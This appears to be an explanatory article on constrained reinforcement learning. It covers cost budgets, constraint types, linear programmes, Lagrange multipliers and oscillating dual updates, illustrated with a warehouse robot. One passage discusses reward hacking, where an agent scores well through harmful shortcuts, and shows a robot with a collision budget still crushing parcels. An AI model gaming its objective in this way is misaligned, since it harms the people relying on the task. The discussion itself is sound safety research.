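# Safe reinforcement learning with cost constraints: auxiliary planning problems and pessimistic exploration

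## Cost constraints and the problem of exploring safely

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as a count of collisions, and the total cost has to stay within a budget. In safe exploration, the budget must hold while the agent is still learning. This is hard because an agent learns about an unfamiliar action mainly by taking it. Most intended applications are physical systems, such as robots, drones and power grids, where an accident during training does the same damage as one afterwards.

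The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which comes from operations research and is older than the deep learning methods that now use it. Later papers cite Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

### The constrained decision problem

An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves through a set of states. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and lands in a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action alone and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. An episode starts in a state that chance picks from an initial distribution $\beta$ and runs for $H$ steps. The value function $V_r^{\pi}(s)$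 is the total reward that the policy earns on average when the episode starts in $s$:

$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big].$$

Averaging over the possible starting states gives a single score for the policy, $J_r(\pi)$.

A CMDP has all of this and two things more, a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a cost budget $d$. The expected cost of an episode, $J_c(\pi)$, has the same formula as $J_r(\pi)$ with $c$ in place of $r$. The problem is then

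$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this version with episodes of fixed length. Other papers let the episode run forever and multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that the sums stay finite. If a problem has several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and budget.

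A robot crosses a warehouse once per episode by one of two routes. The long route earns a reward of 4 and never leads to a collision. The short route earns 10, but the robot has one collision on half of those trips. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2 expected collisions per episode. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $4(1-p) + 10p = 4 + 6p$ and its expected cost is $0.5p$, so the budget limits $p$ to at most 0.4. The best policy within the budget takes the short route 40% of the time and earns 6.4 on average, compared with 10 if there were no budget and 4 for always taking the long route.

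### Why cost stays apart from reward

An engineer could avoid defining a separate cost by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision and using an ordinary learning algorithm on the modified reward. Two papers, from 2016 and 2019, explain much of why safe exploration research kept the cost separate.

Dario Amodei and colleagues described the danger of exploration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). An agent has to take some actions that look poor on present information to learn about its surroundings, but the standard exploration methods ignored danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats untried actions as if they were good. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost point, but a robot helicopter that explores this way can crash. Engineers at the time hand-coded rules to avoid known dangers, such as making the helicopter climb whenever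 it came too near the ground. This works when designers can list in advance everything that might go wrong. They probably cannot do so for an agent that controls a power grid, and the paper called for a more principled approach.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed expressing safety requirements as constraints rather than fixed penalties. No one can work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to do dangerous things, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy puts no limit on what the agent does during training. A constraint sets a budget in the requirement's own units, such as collisions per episode, and engineers can compare the agent's behaviour with it at any point in training. Ray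 and colleagues added that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which a further fall in cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. The budget marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reducing cost below it.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) defines which policies are acceptable and which of those is best, but it doesn't specify how to use only acceptable policies while learning.

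Critics also worried that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong, in which case constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and colleagues replied that an agent can learn a cost function from human judgements, as it can a reward function. They also conjectured that prohibitions would transfer between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against striking people matters whatever the robot is building. That is plausible, but it does not remove the objection. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) go further and write that separating costs from rewards prevents reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly by taking harmful shortcuts. That is true only if the cost function covers the harm in question. A warehouse robot with a limit on collisions but no cost for crushed parcels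 can still crush parcels to save time.

### Four kinds of constraint

A limit on expected cost is one of several ways to define safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven formulations from the literature. Four are enough to show how much they can differ.

**Expected cost per episode**, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_h c(s_h,a_h)] \le d$, is the constraint in the CMDP above. It lets the two-route robot take the short route 40% of the time, which leads to about two hundred collisions over a thousand episodes. The robot satisfies the constraint even in the episodes when it crashes, because the constraint limits the average cost rather than the cost of each episode. Whether this counts as safe depends on what a collision does. The constraint is reasonable if collisions only scuff paint. If they injure people, the designer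 would need a far smaller budget or a different constraint.

**Cost within budget with certainty**, $\Pr_\pi[\sum_h c(s_h,a_h) \le d] = 1$, rules out that gamble. One collision costs 1, five times the budget, so the robot can never take the short route, and it earns 4. This kind of limit suits resources such as battery charge, because charge left over from one day doesn't help a robot that runs flat halfway across the warehouse the next.

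**A limit at every step** requires $c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi$ at each step $h$ with probability 1, where $\xi$ is the limit. Suppose an inspection robot works for twenty steps in a radioactive building, and cost is the dose it absorbs. If its total dose must stay within 10 units with probability 1, it can still take 9 units in a single step and spend the rest of the episode in shelter. A limit of 1 unit per step forbids this but allows the robot to absorb 1 unit at every step, for a total of 20. Neither constraint implies the other here. Wachi and colleagues report that researchers have used per-step limits for planetary exploration and medical treatment. They also describe limits that vary over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

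**A limit on the probability of failure**, also called a joint chance constraint, requires that the chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode be at most some $\delta$. A robot can meet this limit and still exceed a limit on expected cost. If it gets wedged in a corner in one episode out of ten and touches the wall five times before it frees itself, its expected number of contacts is 0.5, which exceeds a budget of 0.2, but its probability of failure is 0.1, which a limit of 0.2 allows. A robot can also meet the cost limit and exceed the probability limit. If a light scrape has a cost of 0.1 and counts as failure, a robot that scrapes the wall once in every episode has an expected cost of 0.1 but a failure probability of 1.

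The two-route robot has at most one collision per episode, at a cost of exactly 1, so for it the expected cost and the probability of failure are the same number. In general there is only an inequality. An episode with any failure in it has at least one unsafe step, and therefore

$$\Pr_\pi[\text{some } s_h \text{ is unsafe}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \mathbb{1}(s_h \text{ is unsafe})\Big],$$

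where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A designer who wants a failure probability below 0.2 can get it by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.2. Much of the literature makes this kind of substitution, because joint chance constraints are difficult to handle directly. The substitute errs on the cautious side: it would reject the robot that gets wedged, although that robot's failure probability was acceptable.

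Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many requirements in robotics are naturally expressed as probabilities of this kind, and that a well-chosen cumulative cost can guarantee them without being equivalent to them. Their method works directly with the failure probability. They used it to train a small drone to fly between waypoints without collision, though they note that the implementation does not meet all the assumptions of their theory. The expected-cost constraint remains the most common choice in research, largely because it is mathematically convenient. Reward and cost then have value functions of the same form, and methods that work for one tend to work for the other, including the method of Lagrange multipliers, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward.

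### The linear programme, and why the best policy may toss a coin

When the states and actions are finite in number and the agent knows the transition probabilities, an exact solution is available. The trick is to stop thinking about the policy and think about how often the agent does each thing. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These state-action frequencies go by the name of the occupation measure. Total reward is simply frequency times reward, added up over all the pairs, and the same holds for cost. Both are linear in $\rho$, although neither is linear in the policy. Altman characterised the frequencies that some policy can achieve and so turned the whole sequential problem into a linear programme:

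$$\max_{\rho \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = \beta(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

The second line ensures that the agent can be in $s'$ only if an episode began there or it moved there from a previous state. Standard software solves the programme, and the policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$. The policy can assign any action to states that the agent never reaches.

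The warehouse robot makes one decision, at the fork, so there are two frequencies, $\rho_{\text{long}}$ and $\rho_{\text{short}}$, which must add up to 1. The programme maximises $4\rho_{\text{long}} + 10\rho_{\text{short}}$ subject to $0.5\rho_{\text{short}} \le 0.2$. The solution is $\rho_{\text{long}} = 0.6$ and $\rho_{\text{short}} = 0.4$.

The coin toss comes from the geometry of the linear programme. A linear programme that has a solution always has one at a corner of its feasible region. Without the budget, the corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, so an ordinary Markov decision process never requires an agent to randomise. The budget cuts off part of the region and creates new corners partway along the edges between deterministic policies. For the robot, the region is the line segment from "always long" to "always short", and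 the cut falls 40% of the way along it. Under a deterministic policy, the robot would have to take the long route every time and would lose 2.4 of its 6.4 reward.

An agent needs little of this randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proved in 1989 that with $K$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. The proof covers finite problems in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward and every deterministic policy has a single group of states to which it keeps returning. For discounted rewards, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proved a similar result in 1996, that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. A robot with a single budget therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, however large the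 building.

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), unlike an ordinary one, the best action in a state can depend on where episodes begin. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, stress that a policy that is optimal for one distribution of starting states may not be optimal for another, so the designer has to solve the problem again when the distribution changes. In the warehouse example, suppose half of the episodes begin in a wing from which only the long route is open. Those episodes use none of the budget, so the robot can use their share at the fork and take the short route there 80% of the time ($0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.2$). Because all episodes share one budget, the right action in one place depends on how much of it the agent uses everywhere else.

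### Learning when the risks are unknown

The linear programme needs the transition probabilities as input. In the learning problem these are unknown, as are the rewards and costs in many versions, so the agent must estimate them from the episodes it runs. In episode $k$ it fixes a policy $\pi_k$, runs it, and adds the data to what it already has before choosing the next policy.

Researchers judge such an agent by two standards, one for reward and one for cost. The first is regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ that meets the constraint:

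$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k) \big).$$

Some regret is unavoidable, but a good algorithm makes it grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The standard for cost is stricter. In the strongest version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ must hold in every episode, where $\delta$ is now the small allowed probability of being misled by unlucky data. Wendl and colleagues put this asymmetry between reward and cost at the centre of safe exploration.

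The two standards have to be applied together. A warehouse robot that always takes the long route never exceeds the budget, but its regret is 2.4 per episode, or 240 over a hundred episodes. One that always takes the short route has a regret of −3.6 per episode, because it earns 10 where the best policy within the budget earns 6.4, but its expected cost is 0.5, two and a half times the budget.

An agent with no prior knowledge of what is safe cannot meet the strict standard from the first episode, as the warehouse example shows. Suppose the two routes are behind two unmarked doors, and the robot knows all the numbers but not which door leads to which route. In its first episode it opens the left door with some probability $q$. Its expected cost is $0.5q$ if the short route is on the left and $0.5(1-q)$ if it is on the right. These add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more, which exceeds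 the budget of 0.2. No value of $q$ is safe in both layouts, and a better algorithm would not help, because the robot has no data to tell the layouts apart before its first trip. A single trip would reveal the layout, since the rewards differ, but by then the violation has happened.

The robot in this example even knew that a perfectly safe policy existed, but it didn't know the policy itself. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction. When the agent knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, their algorithm keeps violation at zero with high probability. When the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what its expected cost is, they warn that zero violation may be impossible, and they aim for a total violation that stays bounded however long learning continues.

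Safe exploration therefore starts from a safe baseline policy, which the designers know meets the constraint before learning begins, even if it performs poorly otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested building one from expert demonstrations and then limiting how far the agent strays from it. The paper also noted that very little prior knowledge can be enough to identify the safer way to learn, as when choosing between buying a tiger and buying a book about tigers. Wendl and colleagues obtain their baseline from previously collected data or a simulator, and they require it to meet the constraint under every model of the environment that is plausible at the outset. This assumption is demanding, and the safety guarantee depends on how well the initial set of models covers the real environment.

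How much a baseline is worth depends on how far below the budget it sits. The safety gap is the budget minus the expected cost of the safe baseline policy, $d - c_0$. In the warehouse the baseline is the long route, with $c_0 = 0$, and the gap is 0.2. The gap is what the agent has to spend on finding things out. Suppose that at the start of each episode the robot tosses a weighted coin, follows the baseline with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and tries something unknown with probability $\varepsilon$. If the worst possible cost of an episode is $c_{\max}$, the expected cost is at most $(1-\varepsilon)c_0 + \varepsilon c_{\max}$, and this stays within the budget as long as

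$$\varepsilon \le \frac{d - c_0}{c_{\max} - c_0}.$$

With $c_{\max} = 1$, the robot may take the short route in 20% of episodes from the first day, even if its data don't rule out a collision on every such trip. It earns 5.2 on average during this period, and each trip provides data on the true risk. If the baseline already costs 0.15, the gap is 0.05 and the robot may take the short route in only about 6% of episodes. With no gap, it may not try anything whose cost it cannot already bound.

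The gap $d - c_0$ also appears in the regret bound that Liu and colleagues prove for their zero-violation algorithm. The bound's leading term is proportional to $1/(d - c_0)$, so reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.05 makes that term four times as large. The actual regret may be well below this upper bound.

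## Putting a price on cost

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises one number and cannot take a separate budget into account. The oldest way to use such an algorithm on a constrained problem is for the designer to choose a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for cost, replace the reward $r(s,a)$ with $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, and solve the result as an unconstrained problem. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) explains that backward induction, which solves an ordinary problem by working from the last step of the episode to the first, may fail once there is a constraint but works on the priced reward.

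If the designer guesses the price, it is the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues warned against. Lagrangian methods instead derive the price from the budget, usually by adjusting the price while the agent learns.

### From a budget to a price

The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is the reward minus a charge for overspending:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

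The price $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the policy that maximises $L$ is the one that maximises the priced reward. The maximum itself, as a function of the price, is the dual function:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

A policy within the budget has $J_c(\pi) - d \le 0$, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Therefore, at every price $\lambda$, $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the budget. The dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the true optimum.

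For the warehouse robot, which takes the short route with probability $p$,

$$L(p,\lambda) = 4 + 6p - \lambda(0.5p - 0.2) = 4 + 0.2\lambda + (6 - 0.5\lambda)\,p.$$

The robot's choice of route depends on the sign of $6 - 0.5\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 12, this is positive, so the robot always takes the short route, at an expected cost of 0.5. When $\lambda$ is above 12, it is negative, so the robot always takes the long route and earns 4. The dual function is therefore $10 - 0.3\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 12 and $4 + 0.2\lambda$ beyond it. Its minimum, at $\lambda = 12$, is 6.4, which equals the optimum of the linear programme, so the duality gap is zero.

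*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that discounted problems have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). This isn't obvious, because reward is not a concave function of the policy and nonconcave problems often do have a gap. The proof uses occupation measures, which are the frequencies of state-action pairs under a policy. Averaging the occupation measures of the best policies for two different budgets gives the occupation measure of another policy, whose reward and cost lie halfway between those of the original two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition implies that the gap is zero.

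For the robot, the best reward is $4 + 12d$ until the budget $d$ reaches 0.5, and 10 from then on. The slope of this function is the multiplier, or price. Below 0.5 it is 12, so the best reward rises at a rate of 12 units per unit of budget. Raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, raises the best reward from 6.4 to 7.6.

Slater's condition also limits how high the price can go. If a policy $\pi_0$ has expected cost $c_0 < d$, then zero gap gives $J_r(\pi^*) = g(\lambda^*) \ge J_r(\pi_0) + \lambda^*(d - c_0)$, and hence

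$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_0)}{d - c_0}.$$

With the long route as $\pi_0$, the bound is $2.4/0.2 = 12$, which happens to be exact. Many algorithms use a bound of this kind to keep the price from growing indefinitely. The bound becomes looser as the safety gap shrinks.

The theorem covers all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that if the network can approximate every policy to within $\epsilon$, the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They tested this on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, while avoiding the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the priced problem exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they made the policy coarser by forcing it to treat neighbouring cells alike, the gap grew, and with the coarsest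 policy the agent could not learn the task. They also admit that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, which makes them less flexible than the theorem requires.

The other qualification applies when the designer is uncertain about the environment and wants the constraint to hold under every model in a set of candidates. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two limits. The duality gap can be positive in this example, but it is zero when the limits coincide. The averaging argument fails because the policy that reproduces an average of two occupation measures depends on the transition probabilities, so a policy that averages correctly in one model does not do so in another.

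### What the price leaves undecided

Zero duality gap concerns the value of the best policy. It does not guarantee that solving the priced problem will produce that policy, and for the robot it won't. At a price of 12, the long route is worth 4 and the short route is worth $10 - 12 \times 0.5 = 4$, so every $p$ from 0 to 1 is an optimal answer to the priced problem. A standard algorithm could return "always short", which exceeds the budget, or "always long", which leaves it unused. At any other price it would return one of these two for certain, so no fixed price singles out the 40% mixture.

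Changing where episodes start can also change the optimal policy without changing the right price. In the earlier variant where half of the episodes begin in another wing, the best policy takes the short route 80% of the time at the fork, but the right price is still 12. Tercan and Ozay show that a price calculated for one distribution of starting states always gives a valid upper bound on the best reward for another. In this variant, the bound equals the best reward, 6.4.

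Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, who also proved the zero-gap theorem, turned this into a general objection in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their monitoring problem, an agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. From the centre it must go to one of the outer regions, and from an outer region it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves solves the problem.

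Suppose the centre gives a reward of 1 per visit and the outer regions give rewards of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the centre, which is more than the requirements allow. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, all three regions give the same reward and every policy is optimal, including the right one, so the designer can't work out how to act from the correct multipliers alone.

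They argue that such cases must be common. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the correctly priced problem. The priced problem is unconstrained, so it also has a deterministic solution. When the constrained problem requires randomness, as it often does, the priced problem must therefore have several solutions, some of which do not solve the constrained problem. This appears to conflict with their 2019 paper, which described the constrained and weighted problems as essentially equivalent. The two claims are compatible only if the problems are equivalent in value but can have different sets of optimal policies.

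On the robot's original states, the budget is a counterexample to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. No reward function on those states, whether or not it is a weighted sum, makes the 40% policy the unique best policy. If the long route earns reward $x$ and the short route earns $y$, the 40% policy earns $0.6x + 0.4y$, which cannot exceed the larger of $x$ and $y$.

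A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the reward may depend on memory. If the robot's state includes a count of its trips, the designer can reward the short route on two trips in every five and penalise it on the other three. A deterministic policy is then uniquely optimal, although it meets the budget only on average over five trips. The defender can also question the goal, because someone who thinks a collision is exactly as bad as losing 12 units of reward would not care how often the robot took the short route. A budget on expected cost can make a designer strictly prefer a gamble to every certain option it combines, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This may be a reason to doubt that such a budget captures what people want. But a designer who is given a budget still has to meet it, and a fixed price won't ensure that.

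### Adjusting the price while learning

The right price depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so dual ascent finds it by trial and error. (Some papers call the same procedure dual descent, because with rewards to maximise the price moves downhill on $g$.) Each round has three steps:

1. With the price at $\lambda_k$, find a policy $\pi_k$ that maximises the priced reward.
2. Run the policy, or evaluate it in a model, to obtain its expected cost $J_c(\pi_k)$.
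3. Raise the price if the cost is above the budget and lower it if the cost is below, without letting it become negative:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the price changes. The update uses the overspend $J_c(\pi_k) - d$ because its negative is the slope of the dual function at $\lambda_k$. The dual function is always convex, so small enough steps bring the price close to the minimum.

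Suppose the robot starts with a price of 1.5 and a step size of 10. Each episode on the short route exceeds the cost budget by 0.3, which raises the price by 3. Each episode on the long route stays 0.2 under the budget, which lowers the price by 2.

| Episode | Price | Route | Expected cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | short | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | short | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | short | 0.5 | 10.5 |
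| 4 | 10.5 | short | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 | long | 0 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 11.5 | short | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 7 | 14.5 | long | 0 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 12.5 | long | 0 | 10.5 |

After episode 8 the price is back at 10.5, and episodes 4 to 8 repeat forever. The robot takes the short route in two of the five episodes in each cycle. Its average cost of 0.2 and average reward of 6.4 exactly match those of the 40% mixture, but none of the policies it uses is that mixture. If an engineer stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot will either break the budget on every trip or never take the short route.

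The update rule itself explains why the average comes out right. Adding up the price changes over $K$ episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

As long as the price stays bounded, the total constraint violation stays bounded too, and the average violation shrinks towards zero. This is a weak form of safety because low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones in the total.

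A smaller step size keeps the price nearer to 12, but the best response still switches routes whenever the price crosses 12. It also lengthens the dangerous opening phase. With $\eta = 1$, the robot takes the short route for about 35 episodes before the price first reaches 12, and its overspend by then is about 10.5, compared with 1.2 in the first four episodes of the table. The price starts too low and rises only when the robot violates the constraint. A designer could start with a high price, but has to guess how high, and the agent may then learn little about the task.

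In large problems, solving the priced problem again for every new price takes too long. Primal-dual methods instead improve the policy by one gradient step (a small change in the direction that raises the priced reward) and then update the price. The policy no longer jumps, but it lags behind the price. Suppose the robot's price is low, so $p$ climbs towards 1. The overspend raises the price past 12, and $p$ begins to fall. The price keeps rising while $p$ is above 0.4, so by the time $p$ reaches 0.4, the price is well above 12 and $p$ keeps falling. The price then falls, again too late, so the pair $(p, \lambda)$ circles the solution $(0.4, 12)$ without settling on it.

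Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured the lag in their monitoring problem. In a run of 400,000 short episodes, one multiplier crossed, around episode 382,000, the value at which the agent should have changed its behaviour, but the policy didn't change until around episode 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, and the temporary violation was larger than when the agent had already learned a response to every multiplier value.

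### Averaging the policies, or carrying the price in the state

If the policies are right on average, one remedy is to keep them all and pick one at random. The robot would store the five policies of a cycle. If it draws a new one for each episode, it takes the short route with probability 0.4 and meets the budget. If an engineer draws one policy and installs it permanently, there is a 40% chance that the robot will always take the short route. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures for this reason and because the agent has to store every policy from training. With neural networks, averaging the weights is not an easy way around this, because it does not average the networks' behaviour.

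Mixtures are less troublesome inside a planner. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), the agent runs many rounds of price adjustment within its estimated model before each episode, mixes the resulting policies, and then acts. The swings happen only in the model, and the agent uses only the mixture in the environment. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, up to constants and logarithms, to find a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. This matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint. Finding a policy that stays within the budget takes about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost of any policy. Both counts apply only to the policy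 at the end of learning, so policies used earlier may exceed the budget.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the solution by treating the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the agent sees many combinations of state and price and learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that maximises the priced reward at whatever price it is given. The price is not updated during training. After deployment, the policy stays fixed and the update rule runs continuously, so the price rises after overspending and falls after underspending. The price therefore tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its constraints, and the agent changes its behaviour when the shortfall gets large.

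They proved that an agent run this way satisfies its constraints over the long term with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and unbiased estimates of each policy's performance. In a simulation, an agent in a square arena had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

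The price now varies, which answers the objection about fixed prices but only partly addresses safety. A limit on the long-run average still allows the cost to exceed that limit for any finite length of time, and the warehouse robot would still alternate between certain violation and excessive caution. Memory suits the monitoring task because the agent can make up time in a neglected region later, but a week of careful driving cannot undo an injury.

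### Damping the swings

Another line of work changes the Lagrangian so that the policies settle down. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence: the final policy is itself close to optimal, with no averaging. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, add two terms:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big).$$

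Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. The entropy term rewards randomness, so there is now a single optimal policy even when two routes tie. The quadratic term pulls the price slightly towards zero at every update.

The effect of entropy is easy to see with the robot. With $\tau = 1$ and the entropy term alone, the best response to a price $\lambda$ is

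$$p(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 - 0.5\lambda)}}.$$

As the price rises through 12, the probability of taking the short route falls smoothly, from 62% at a price of 11 to 50% at 12 and 27% at 14. It equals 40% at a price of about 12.81, so there is now a price that produces the right mixture. Starting again from 1.5 with a step size of 10, the price reaches 12.74 after seven updates, and the robot takes the short route 41% of the time. The cycling has stopped, but the initial violation remains because the cost approaches the budget from above, so every policy along the way exceeds it.

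The quadratic term helps the convergence proofs but introduces a small bias. The multiplier stops moving when the term's pull towards zero balances the upward push from exceeding the budget, which happens at $J_c(\pi) - d = \tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.001$ and a multiplier of about 12, the robot's expected cost settles at 0.212 rather than 0.2. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the bias but also weakens the damping. A designer can offset the bias by tightening the budget slightly during training.

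Müller and colleagues proved that the last policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, in reward and in every constraint, after a number of updates proportional to $\varepsilon^{-10}$, a rate they called slow. In later work on discounted problems, Lu and colleagues need about $\varepsilon^{-5}$ policy updates when they alternate one policy step with one price step. The exponent falls to 3.5 if training starts from a nearly optimal policy for the initial price. With $K$ policy steps for each price step, the count becomes $\varepsilon^{-(2 + 3/2^K)}$, which approaches $\varepsilon^{-2}$ as $K$ grows. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out constants and logarithms, the 2024 method by Müller and colleagues needs ten billion updates and the one-step method with a good start needs about 3,200. With more policy steps per price step, the count approaches 100.

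Some earlier methods had faster theoretical rates, with work growing only like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, but they assumed that episodes have some chance of starting in every state. This is false for a robot that always leaves from its charging dock. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption, though their proofs, in the versions quoted here, assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly.

An agent that has to learn the environment at the same time does worse. Müller and colleagues bound its total violation over $K$ episodes, counting only the amounts by which episodes exceed the cost limit, by a multiple of $K^{0.93}$. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks at least as fast as $K^{-0.07}$. At that rate, halving the average would take about 20,000 times as many episodes. The bound is probably loose, but it was the first for an efficient primal-dual algorithm that did not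 let cautious episodes cancel out violations.

Their simulations support this. On randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps, the standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run. Changing its learning rate affected how often it oscillated but not how large the oscillations were. The regularised version settled down, although its settings had to be chosen by experiment because those from the theory would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit. Lu and colleagues show the same contrast on a problem with two actions, about the size of the robot's. These results are good evidence about the cause of the oscillation, but they provide little evidence about how regularisation works with large neural networks.

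### Priced costs in deep reinforcement learning

Primal-dual training became the standard baseline in deep reinforcement learning because it is easy to add to existing code. The programmer trains a second value network for cost, subtracts the cost times a multiplier from the reward, and updates the multiplier during training. Some developers of language models use the same update to set the penalty for harmful output.

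Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, made this baseline popular. Simulated robots drove to goals, pressed buttons or pushed boxes among hazards, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps. Agents trained on reward alone scored well but went far over the budget. Adding a learned multiplier to two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO, brought the cost near the budget by the end of training. Constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method that tries to respect the constraint at each update, controlled cost less well. The comparison showed that a simple multiplier could work with neural networks, but it did not show safe exploration, since the agents learned what to avoid by running into it. Ray and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the total cost over training alongside the cost of the final policy.

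In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel observed oscillation in these larger systems too and treated it as a control engineering problem. The usual update makes the price proportional to the sum of past overspending. Engineers call this integral control, and on its own it tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues added one term that responds to the present overspend and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. The price can then rise before many violations have accumulated, and fall sooner afterwards. This reduces the delay, but the price still responds to costs the agent has already incurred.

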